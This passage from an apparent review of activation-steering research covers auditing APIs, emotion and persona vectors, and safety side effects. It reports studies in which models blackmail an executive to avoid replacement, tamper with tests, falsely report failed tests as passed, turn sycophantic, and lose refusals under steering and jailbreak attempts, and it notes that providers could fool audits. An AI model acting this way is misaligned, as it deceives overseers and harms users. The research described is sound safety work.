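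The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) looks more promising when the weights are public. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt, and ranks the service's answer among them. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so clustered ranks show that something has changed. This test, too, was designed to detect substitution, and whether it would detect a weak steering vector would depend on how much the vector changed the scores used for ranking. If an audit relies on unusual prompts, a dishonest provider could also recognise them and answer with the genuine model.

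Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove that the operator had steered the model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* lists other possible causes, including a newer version of the model, a different system prompt or a change in how it picks tokens. A rule requiring operators to disclose steering would therefore be hard to enforce from outside. A regulator might show that a chatbot was more partisan than the original model, but would probably need access to the operator's systems to find out why.

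Trusted hardware could provide some of that access without exposing the whole system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses secure processors that could prove which model a provider is running, if providers agreed to use them. The proof would have to cover the code that runs the model as well as its weights to detect steering, because steering leaves the weights unchanged.

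## Does steering supply expertise or only its manner?

Even if an auditor could prove that a company was running the "tax adviser" vector it advertised, customers would still need to know whether the vector made the model better at tax or only made it sound like a tax adviser. The hope of building specialised models by steering depends on the answer. So does part of the fear of misuse, because a criminal gains little from a model that only sounds like a chemist.

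### Manner, hidden knowledge and new ability

People who say that steering turns a model into an expert may mean only that the model takes on an expert's manner, using an expert's vocabulary and raising the concerns an expert would. Researchers can test this by asking a person or another model whether the answers suit the role. Davarmanesh and colleagues report a score of this kind, 96.5% for experts.

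A stronger claim is that steering brings out knowledge the model already had but didn't express. According to UC San Diego, the *Science* team think their results suggest this. Testing it requires questions with known answers. The steered model has to get more of them right than the unsteered model, and the unsteered model has to be able to reach the same answers another way, such as with a hint or repeated attempts. Models certainly have some hidden knowledge of this sort. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes correct a wrong answer when a prompt tells it to review its work. Because prompts can also bring out some of this knowledge, a fair test would compare the steered model with a well-prompted one.

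The strongest claim about steering is that it gives a model an ability it didn't have before. To support this, researchers would need to show that the steered model gives correct answers that the unsteered model never gives, whatever the prompt and however many times they try. The clearest test uses facts from after the model's training data ends, since no prompt could have drawn them out of the unsteered model. The claim is much harder to establish for a skill such as proving theorems, because a better prompt or more attempts might have worked without steering.

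A specialist could be useful without meeting that standard. Suppose a model contains the information that two drugs interact, but this appears in only half of the answers where it matters. A vector that made it appear every time could prevent harm without adding any knowledge. The vector would not help with a drug too new to be in the model's training data.

### Why a fixed vector can't add many facts

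Steering normally adds the same vector at every token, whatever the user asks. At the last layer, it is easy to work out what this does. The model gives each possible next token a score by multiplying the activation, number by number, with a list of weights for that token and adding the products. Leaving aside a step that rescales the activation, its preference for one answer over another is

m = (w₁ − w₂) · h

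Here h is the activation, w₁ and w₂ are the lists for the two answers, and the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Adding α times the vector u changes the preference to

m′ = m + α(w₁ − w₂) · u

The added term doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every question.

Suppose a model is asked whether two drugs interact with alcohol, and the right answer is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. The model answers "yes" when its score is positive and "no" when it is negative. It scores the first drug −1 and the second −3, so it answers "no" to both. A vector that adds 2 changes the scores to 1 and −1, which makes both answers correct. The weights already distinguished the two drugs, and steering only corrected a general bias towards "no". If the training text had never mentioned either drug, the score might have been −1 for both. Any vector would then move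 both scores by the same amount, and the model would get one of the drugs wrong at every steering strength.

A vector added at an earlier layer is more flexible, because its effect on later layers can vary with the text. Pushing the model towards pharmacology might cause those layers to retrieve facts about drugs that they would not otherwise use. But they can only retrieve what the weights contain. A researcher could perhaps train a vector to produce one new answer, or a handful, in the right context, but thousands of unrelated facts would each need a different change.

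Fine-tuning can make those separate changes because it alters the weights, and Chen and Arditi's model learned most of its 1,000 new facts this way. A developer could also put the new facts in the prompt. Steering is better suited to habits that help with almost any question, such as checking a calculation before giving the result.

### The number theorist's proofs

An answer can do well on style and still be wrong, as an invented example shows. A developer extracts a "number theorist" vector and asks the steered model whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The model mentions Euler, relates the formula to imaginary quadratic fields, and enthusiastically concludes that the result is always prime. A judge of style would have no reason to mark this down. Both references are accurate, but the conclusion is false, because when n is 40 the formula gives 1,681, which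 is 41 × 41.

To test for ability, the developer could give the model 200 theorems to prove, with and without steering, and check the proofs with a program that accepts one only if every step follows. If the model proves about 40 either way, but steering raises its score for sounding like a number theorist from 5% to 95%, the vector has supplied only the manner of an expert.

Suppose instead that the steered model proves 60. The developer should then give the unsteered model a hundred attempts at each of the 20 extra theorems. If it proves every one at least once, steering has made rare successes reliable, which is valuable but isn't a new ability. If it still can't prove some of them with any prompt the developer can think of, steering may have added a new ability.

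The developer would also have to fix the steering coefficient in advance. If each theorem were counted at whichever of ten coefficients worked best, as the 512-concept benchmark does with its questions, the steered model would get ten attempts at every proof. An unsteered model would probably prove more than 40 theorems with ten attempts at each. Steering with a random vector of the same length would be another useful check, since any disturbance might occasionally get a model out of a bad line of reasoning.

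### Accuracy when the manner changes

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) scored both manner and correctness. They used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool, which takes a description of a behaviour and has a model write examples with and without that behaviour. The tool then finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets. The 14 behaviours included several that a developer might want in an expert, such as being professional, technical, analytical or authoritative.

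The researchers asked two Llama models three questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which include law, medicine and accounting, and told the models to reason before answering. A small OpenAI model rated how well each response showed the behaviour, on a scale up to 5.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | Llama 3.3 70B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
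| No instruction | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Steering changed the manner of the answers more than prompting did, but accuracy dropped sharply. On the smaller model, steering towards an educational manner left 24.7% of answers correct, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Steering towards humour and emotion left 32.2% and 33.3% correct. Answers were already rated highly for professional and technical behaviour before steering, as one would expect with exam questions, so steering could add little expert manner.

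Some of the lost accuracy doesn't reflect lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it didn't mark its final choice in the required format, which happened mostly when the response was incoherent. The model may still have known the answer, but an incoherent response would be of little use to someone using the model.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because the prompts hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, raising its rating by only 0.02, so it isn't surprising that the model stayed as accurate as it did. A fairer test would weaken the steering until it affected the manner as little as the prompt did, and then compare accuracy. On the smaller model, however, combining the prompt with Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour and more correct answers than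 Auto Steer alone, so the loss of accuracy isn't simply a result of a stronger manner.

Prompting a model for a particular manner changed accuracy by about two percentage points or less, averaged over the 14 behaviours. A vector extracted from similar prompts therefore probably won't add many correct answers. This is only indirect evidence about expert roles, since none of the 14 instructions named a profession, and a vector can change a model's behaviour more than the prompts it came from.

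### Code with checkable answers

The *Science* study's best evidence of improved ability comes from translating Python into C++, where Beaglehole and colleagues found that steering did better than prompting. Code suits this kind of test because anyone can run the translated program and see whether it behaves like the original.

The result fits the claim about hidden knowledge. A model that can translate Python into C++ must already have learned a good deal about both languages, and steering may have made it use that knowledge more consistently. The result doesn't suggest that the model learned a new language. UC San Diego calls the tasks that improved "narrow, precise", and few specialist jobs would fit that description. So far, Davarmanesh and colleagues only hope that their method will lead to models specialised for particular fields.

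*Activation Steering for Robust Type Prediction in CodeLLMs* (2024) comes closer to isolating hidden knowledge. In some programming languages, a programmer can label a variable with its type, such as text or a whole number. The researchers asked models to fill in missing labels. For example, in a short Python function that checks whether s is the same when reversed, the correct label for s is text. They then edited programs in ways that preserved their meaning but made the models predict the wrong type, and used steering to restore the correct prediction.

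The model had predicted the type correctly before the edit, so it evidently had the knowledge it needed. Steering several neighbouring layers raised accuracy significantly. Vectors made from TypeScript programs were also very effective on Python programs, and vice versa. The vectors would probably not have transferred so well if they had merely favoured particular words, because types are written differently in the two languages. The researchers think the models probably have a representation of types that both languages share.

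Steering succeeds here on a task with a definite right answer. But the task is small. The model supplies a single label, and the researchers know exactly what made it fail. A doctor reading a patient's notes seldom knows in advance what kind of mistake the model will make.

### Steering the stages of an argument

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tried to improve reasoning by steering different personas at different points in an answer. Their eight personas come from a psychologist's account of how people solve mathematical problems. The Interpreter restates the problem, the Analyst looks for its structure, and the Planner, Explorer and Solver work towards a solution. The Verifier checks results, the Monitor tracks progress and confusion, and the Arbiter commits to an answer. The researchers use "polylogue" to mean the changing activity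 of the personas' vectors, not to suggest that the model contains eight voices.

They extracted each persona vector by difference in means, using contrasting instructions such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". They had four models answer 2,660 questions from MMLU-Pro and measured the projection onto every vector at each token. They split each answer into 20 successive parts, averaged the projections within each part, and then fitted a statistical model to find which averages predicted a correct answer. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct answers tended to have higher projections onto the Interpreter vector in the opening part and onto the Planner and Arbiter vectors near the end.

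The researchers turned the five strongest of these patterns into a steering schedule for each model. They added a persona's vector at the points in the answer where that persona predicted success and subtracted it where the persona predicted failure. They tested the schedules on 504 new questions, 36 from each of 14 fields, including law and health.

| Model | Correct, unsteered | Correct, steered | Change in questions |
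|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.3% | 64.1% | +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 62.3% | 64.5% | +11 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B | 44.4% | 48.8% | +22 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% | −73 |

The gain of 4 questions could easily be chance. The study doesn't include estimates of statistical significance, and without them even the gain of 11 isn't convincing. The gain of 22 is harder to dismiss. But Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, lost about twice as many correct answers as the other three models gained combined.

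Herrmann and colleagues don't know why that model did so badly, but they suspect that steering either made the text less fluent or activated personas at the wrong time. They had chosen each model's layer and steering coefficient earlier in the project, using a different set of traits that included creativity and agreeableness. Phi-4-reasoning received 2.5, the highest coefficient they tried, while the Llama model that gained most received 0.5, the lowest. Excessive steering strength is an obvious possible cause, although coefficients aren't directly comparable between models.

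It is also unclear whether the personas had much to do with the improvements. Eight random directions predicted correct answers about as well as the eight persona vectors did, so the predictions didn't depend on the directions representing planning or checking. A pattern that predicts success also may not cause it. In the DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was high Monitor activity at the very end, but the Monitor may have still been active then because the question was hard. Suppressing it wouldn't make the question easier, and Herrmann and colleagues warn that doing so could be harmful where self-checking matters.

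Some of the gains might come from models finishing more answers within the researchers' limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. Models trained to reason at length can run past such a limit before they answer. In one example, steering towards the Arbiter in the fourth paragraph made the DeepSeek model commit to a solution and stop. If this happened often, steering could have raised the score without improving the reasoning.

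### Vectors trained on correct answers

The most impressive gains in ability come from vectors trained directly on a task rather than extracted from a persona. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning on mathematical problems to train one steering vector per layer. Across a range of models and mathematical benchmarks, the steered models were as accurate as models whose weights had all been trained with reinforcement learning. For a model with 8 billion weights, the vectors added only about 130,000 parameters, or 0.0016%.

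This result is the strongest evidence that a fixed vector can change more than a model's tone. It is also the most direct comparison with training the weights, and steering matched it. But this vector was trained by repeatedly adjusting it to produce more correct answers, whereas a "mathematician" vector comes from comparing two sets of prompts. The result therefore supports adding vectors as a way to change what a model can do, but offers little support for finding those vectors by naming a kind of expert.

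*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a second paper from the same group, examines how such vectors work and makes the slightly weaker claim that they account for a large part of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The vector at the last layer acted mainly on the first token of the answer, much as if that token had been replaced with another. A vector that mostly changes how an answer begins can't contain much mathematics. A more natural explanation for the improvement is that the model could already solve more problems than it usually did, and a different opening made it more likely to approach them properly.

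If so, reinforcement learning on the full weights may also have brought out existing ability in these experiments, since it achieved no more than the vectors did. Steering might then replace this training for some specialist models, without teaching them new facts. A hospital could try training vectors on cases with known diagnoses, though this would take far more work than extracting a "cardiologist" vector from a few hundred prompts. It would be most likely to succeed with a model that already knew the medicine but reasoned badly from it.

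## Can a mood or trait be changed without disturbing judgement and safety?

A hospital that trained such a vector would still have to check what else it changed. A cardiology model that diagnoses better is no improvement if it also becomes too unlikely to contradict a frightened patient or too likely to answer a dangerous request. Researchers have already found similar side effects. Subtracting a persona vector from a finished model reduced its general capability, and adding a hallucination vector during fine-tuning changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

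Changes in mood deserve particular suspicion because a developer might well assume that a calmer or friendlier tone is harmless. Moods were also the easiest class of concept to steer in most tests on the 512-concept benchmark.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed study of moods inside a model is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They ran the stories through the model, recorded its activations, and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

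A vector made from stories might respond only to emotional words, so the researchers checked the vectors in several ways. Across a large and varied collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Similar emotions also had similar vectors. In a stricter test, a user tells the model how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they have taken and asks for advice, and the researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied and the "calm" vector became less active, although the wording was no more emotional.

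The vectors also influenced the model's stated preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, some appealing, such as being trusted with something important, and some repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. They offered these in pairs and recorded which one the model chose. It tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of those vectors while the model read an option increased its preference for that option. So a developer who adds a cheerful mood to a specialist model may also change which tasks it favours, and the model would be a worse specialist if it found harmful requests more attractive.

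Emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions and may return to the Assistant's at the end. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, an account from Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, explains that when a text has several characters, the model represents each one's emotions separately.

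### Blackmail and impossible tasks

Anthropic then tested whether a mood could push the model into serious misconduct. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios.

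The "desperate" vector was active while the model read other people's desperate emails. It became active again as the model reasoned about its own deadline and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model resumed routine messages. Steering showed that the vector contributed to the decision, since adding desperation made blackmail more common and adding calm made it less common. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила «эмоциональные векторы» в Claude и научилась управлять ими*, a Russian news report on the study, gives a blackmail rate of 72% with added desperation. Subtracting calm produced the most extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

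Anthropic ran this test on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely behaves this way. The 22% therefore does not estimate how often a customer's assistant would blackmail anyone. The experiment is informative because the model's conduct changed with its mood while the scenario stayed the same.

Two other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as though the model had become less hesitant. A developer who wanted a confident assistant might weaken nervousness without expecting this effect.

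The second set of tests used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then wrote a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, which passed the tests but would fail on ordinary lists. The activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed. Steering towards desperation again increased cheating, and steering towards calm reduced it. According to The Insider, the cheating rate rose from 5% to 70% as the researchers steered more strongly towards desperation.

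### Why calm writing proves little

When the researchers subtracted calm, the model cheated with obvious agitation, writing "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and celebrating when the tests passed. Adding desperation increased cheating just as much, but sometimes the model's reasoning was methodical and composed, with no signs of stress in the transcript.

A steering vector can change a model's decisions without visibly changing its writing, because the vector affects every choice the model makes and some choices are easier to change than others. Training has given the Assistant a strong habit of composed writing. If honest effort and a shortcut are almost equally probable, modest steering may change which one the model picks but be far too weak to make it write in capitals. Anthropic doesn't establish that this is the mechanism, but it would explain why the model's writing differed so much between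 the two steering experiments.

Anthropic's warning about training concerns the same gap between text and activations. Suppose a developer penalises every answer that expresses panic. The model might stop representing desperation when its code fails, or it might still represent it but stop writing about it. The penalty depends only on the words, so either change would avoid it. In the second case, the pressure to cheat would remain and the developer would have removed the visible warning. Anthropic thinks this could teach a model a general habit of concealment, and prefers systems that express such states openly. It presents this as a risk and doesn't report an experiment in which training had that result.

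These results don't show that Claude feels anything. A model trained to predict human writing needs to represent desperation, because desperate people write and act differently from calm ones. The same vector is active whether the desperate party is an executive in an email, a character in a story or the Assistant, so its activity doesn't show that the model itself is suffering. Steering shows that the representation affects behaviour, which it could do whether or not the model experiences anything. Anthropic therefore uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions.

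Even that phrase may claim too much. Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argues that emotions in living things interpret a situation and then reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions in response. Claude's vectors partly fit the first role. Gross finds mixed evidence for the second, since the vectors alter the model's output without reorganising its processing in this way. The consistent pattern that Anthropic found for each emotion also fits poorly with research on people, whose brain activity during the same emotion varies a great deal. But developers can act on the findings without settling this question, since the cheating is real either way.

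### How much pressure to remove

If desperation leads a model to cheat, the obvious remedy is to subtract desperation. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tried this on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and also tested their own vector for a task that is going badly. They had the model write stories about 50 everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating or emotional words, and took the difference between its mean activations on the two sets.

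The vector tracked failure quite specifically. When the researchers told the model that its fix had failed the tests for the first time, the second time and so on, the projection onto it rose until about the tenth failure. Changing the number of seconds the test had taken, given in the next sentence of the prompt, had no comparable effect.

They then steered the model on a coding task with contradictory tests. Without steering, it cheated in 97% of runs by tampering with the tests. The steering strengths below are fractions of the activation's length, so −0.25 means subtracting a vector a quarter as long as the activation. The last column covers only runs without cheating and gives the share of replies to a failed test in which the model pointed out the contradiction.

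| Steering strength | Runs with cheating | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

The strongest setting has the best result in the middle column, but in 13 of 20 runs at that setting, the model kept reporting that the tests had passed, even immediately after receiving a message that they had failed. It had stopped cheating because it no longer registered the failure. A hospital that measured only misconduct would therefore have chosen this setting.

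The results were much better at −0.25. The model recognised the contradiction, persisted with honest fixes for longer, and maintained its scores on general ability tests. It still cheated in well over a third of runs, and when it didn't cheat, it kept submitting fixes until it ran out of attempts instead of stopping to report that the task was impossible. Subtracting the desperation vector at the same strength reduced cheating less.

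These steering strengths are also far larger than the model's natural fluctuations, which may be why the useful range is so narrow. In the ten turns before the model began cheating, the projection onto the vector rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, roughly a tenth of the change made by steering at 0.25. The results come from very few tasks, and the pattern varied between models. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the vector distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures.

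### Warmth and accuracy

A friendly manner is probably the trait that companies most often add on purpose. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured its drawbacks in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They changed the models by fine-tuning, not steering, so their results concern the link between warmth and accuracy and don't directly measure the effect of a warmth vector.

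They took 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the model's replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights up to GPT-4o. They tested the models on questions with checkable answers, covering general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

Warmth increased errors by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest rise, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average in the main comparison. The researchers also added a sentence to some questions, either expressing the user's feelings, such as sadness, or stating a wrong answer as the user's own belief.

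| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The overall pattern is still worrying for a medical assistant, because its users would include sad people with mistaken beliefs about their health. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a user's false belief. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one offered sympathy and told them they were right.

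Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Warm answers were shorter, but errors still rose by 7 points after accounting for length. Fine-tuning alone did not explain the rise either, because training three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies did little harm and in some conditions reduced errors by up to 13 points. A system prompt asking for warmth had similar effects to warmth training, but they were smaller and less consistent.

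They suspect the cause is human writing, in which people often soften or avoid the truth to protect a relationship. If they are right, a model that learns warmth from such text also learns the avoidance, and a warmth vector extracted from that model would probably carry some of it. Anthropic's study may show this effect. The Insider reports that strengthening Claude's "loving" vector made the model stop objecting to users even where it should have.

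Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the training changed how the models balanced accuracy against other aims in conversation, but left their knowledge and safeguards largely unchanged.

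### Overlapping directions

Steering, in contrast, can weaken the safeguards themselves, and the reason is partly geometric. Let u be the vector for the trait a developer wants and w the vector for something that should stay the same, both of length 1. The overlap between them is their cosine, which here is simply the projection of one onto the other. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Adding α times u changes the projection onto w from p to

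p′ = p + α(u · w)

Suppose u stands for warmth, w stands for agreeing with the user, and the cosine between them is 0.3. If the developer pushes by 2 along u, the projection onto w rises by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the model gets extra agreement that the developer didn't ask for. If w instead stands for refusing harmful requests and the cosine is −0.3, the same push lowers refusal by 0.6. Some overlap is unavoidable because a model's concept vectors can't all be at right angles.

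Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open-weight models of 3 billion to 32 billion weights with vectors for traits that have no explicit connection to refusal, and counted how often the models answered harmful requests. With plain requests, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests included simple attempts to get round the model's safeguards, some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

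A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. For example, one vector for a prejudiced attitude made the models refuse more. The vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. In the test where the effects were clearest, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Within the Qwen family, larger models reacted more strongly to the same overlap with the refusal direction, so a more capable specialist might be easier to disturb.

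An overlap that strengthens refusal also makes a model less useful. The vector for the prejudiced attitude made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, and a medical assistant needs to be able to discuss overdoses with a nurse.

Overlap with one refusal direction can't be the whole explanation. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise the share of harmful requests a model answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and that steering with ordinary, harmless concepts has a comparable effect. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A push of 2 would therefore move the activation only about 0.03 along the refusal direction. Perhaps any sufficiently large push produces activations unlike those the later layers were trained on, and refusal is one of the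 first behaviours to degrade.

Weakening a model's safeguards by a few per cent is a small effect for someone trying to break them, but a large one for a company that answers a million requests a day and never intended to change them. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found the same problem when steering was used for practical purposes. Steering Llama and Gemma models to produce a particular output format also weakened their refusals.

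### Removing the overlap

The most direct remedy is to subtract the unwanted part from the vector before using it:

u′ = u − (u · w)w

If the trait vector has a cosine of 0.3 with w, subtracting 0.3 times w leaves a vector at right angles to w, so adding it no longer changes the projection onto w at that layer. A push of 2 now raises the intended trait by 2 × (1 − 0.09) = 1.82 instead of 2, but a slightly larger coefficient makes up the difference.

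When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their vectors in this way, the disturbance to safety fell by only about 15% to 25% in most of the models. This is surprisingly little, given how well the overlap had predicted the disturbance. They offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one. Later layers may also transform the corrected vector and restore some of the refusal component. The first explanation would also account for the overlap's accurate predictions, if vectors that oppose the measured refusal direction tend to oppose the others too.

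A developer could respond by removing more directions from the warmth vector, but the losses in the intended effect add up. Suppose ten safety directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the warmth vector. Removing all ten takes away 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 of the intended effect, so a push of 2 raises warmth by only 0.2. Restoring the original strength would take a coefficient ten times as large, which brings back the dangers of a large push.

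Removing agreement from a warmth vector also assumes that the two overlap by accident. If warmth in human writing partly consists of letting mistakes pass, then agreement is part of what the vector represents, and a version without it may no longer sound warm to users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the training instead, by rewarding warmth and accuracy together or by using examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both traits. Anthropic similarly proposes choosing training text that shows people staying resilient under pressure, so that a model is less likely to associate failed tests with desperation.

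### Steering only when needed

A fixed vector disturbs every answer, including those that needed no correction. It would be better to intervene only when a projection leaves its normal range, as activation capping does. With a calm vector applied this way, an assistant would respond to routine questions exactly as the original model would, including any refusals, and any side effects would occur only while the correction was active.

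Whether this works depends on the trigger. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that 73% of Qwen's runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level of the task-going-badly projection at which other runs cheated, so a trigger set at that level would interfere with most honest runs. The rise in the projection within a run was more useful. Given one run with cheating and one without, it ranked them correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to decide which transcripts a person should read, but weak grounds for altering the model automatically.

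Emotion vectors also respond to other people's emotions, which complicates steering. A trigger based on desperation might fire when the assistant reads a message from a desperate patient, and steering it towards calm could then make it respond less urgently to an emergency. Claude's "afraid" vector rose with the Tylenol dose, which was appropriate because larger doses are more dangerous.

Anthropic suggests using a spike in desperation or panic as an early warning that prompts closer scrutiny of the model's output. On an impossible coding task, for example, the system could pause and ask a person whether the tests are right. This requires no steering, so it leaves the model's judgement untouched, and it might also solve the problem.

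Companies that steer a model will need to test it while it is steered, as *Steering Externalities* recommends, and at the coefficient they plan to use. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models would have passed a test of refusals alone, and the Qwen model that reported failed tests as successes would have passed a test of cheating alone. The test set for a hospital's assistant should include messages from unhappy patients who are confidently wrong, and a few tasks that can't be done.

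## Does the control last?

Most of the experiments so far judged short answers from one version of a model. In daily use, steering has to keep working in conversations that may run for hours, where the text the model reads keeps changing and some users will try to argue it out of its character. It also has to keep working after the developer changes the model. Fine-tuning on new examples changes the weights, and the newer model that eventually replaces the old one may not share its directions at all.

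### The Assistant Axis

Developers most often want to preserve the helpful Assistant persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five system prompts. A judging model discarded the answers that didn't show the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. They also collected answers in which the model behaved normally.

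The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = a − r

Here a is the mean activation when the model acts as the Assistant, and r is the mean of the vectors for roles that the model fully adopted. The researchers computed the difference between a and r separately at each layer. A persona vector comes from the same kind of subtraction, but with one opposite character as the comparison instead of hundreds of different ones.

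Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most. They didn't use the Assistant's answers in this search, but they found a direction similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine above 0.71 between the two at the middle layer of every model. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits are at the other. The Assistant is almost at the far end on the consultants' side. Resemblance to the Assistant therefore seems to be the main way a model's characters differ.

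Steering along the axis changed the identity the model gave. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When it was also steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

### How conversations move a model

To measure persona drift, Lu and colleagues had three stronger models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations they moved well away from it, whichever model played the user.

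What is called "drift" seems to be mainly a response to the user's latest message rather than a gradual loss of the persona. The researchers used the meaning of that message to predict the model's position on the axis. Their predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in the next reply (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user writes next.

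Distance from the Assistant carries some risk. The researchers gave models a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. A model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it complied, and models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon was especially dangerous, so position on the axis isn't enough to tell whether a character is harmful.

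The reassuring result for coding may not hold in longer sessions. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some of which ran to thousands of steps. They copied a session at various points, set the coding task aside in the copy, and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A typical model said in a new chat that it had no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python and say why. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length.

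They ran one session through 23 models and scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept the Assistant's usual manner. In 17 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 compared with the filler. The change had often appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards, which fits the finding that position depends more on recent text than on the number of turns.

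Ding and colleagues measured how models answered, not their activations, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. Much of this drift seems harmless, since many users would welcome a straight answer about Python. But it caused practical problems in ordinary chat, where models ignored instructions about output format and wrote longer answers. On the coding task itself, the session's history helped models use tools more accurately, probably because it contained useful information about the task.

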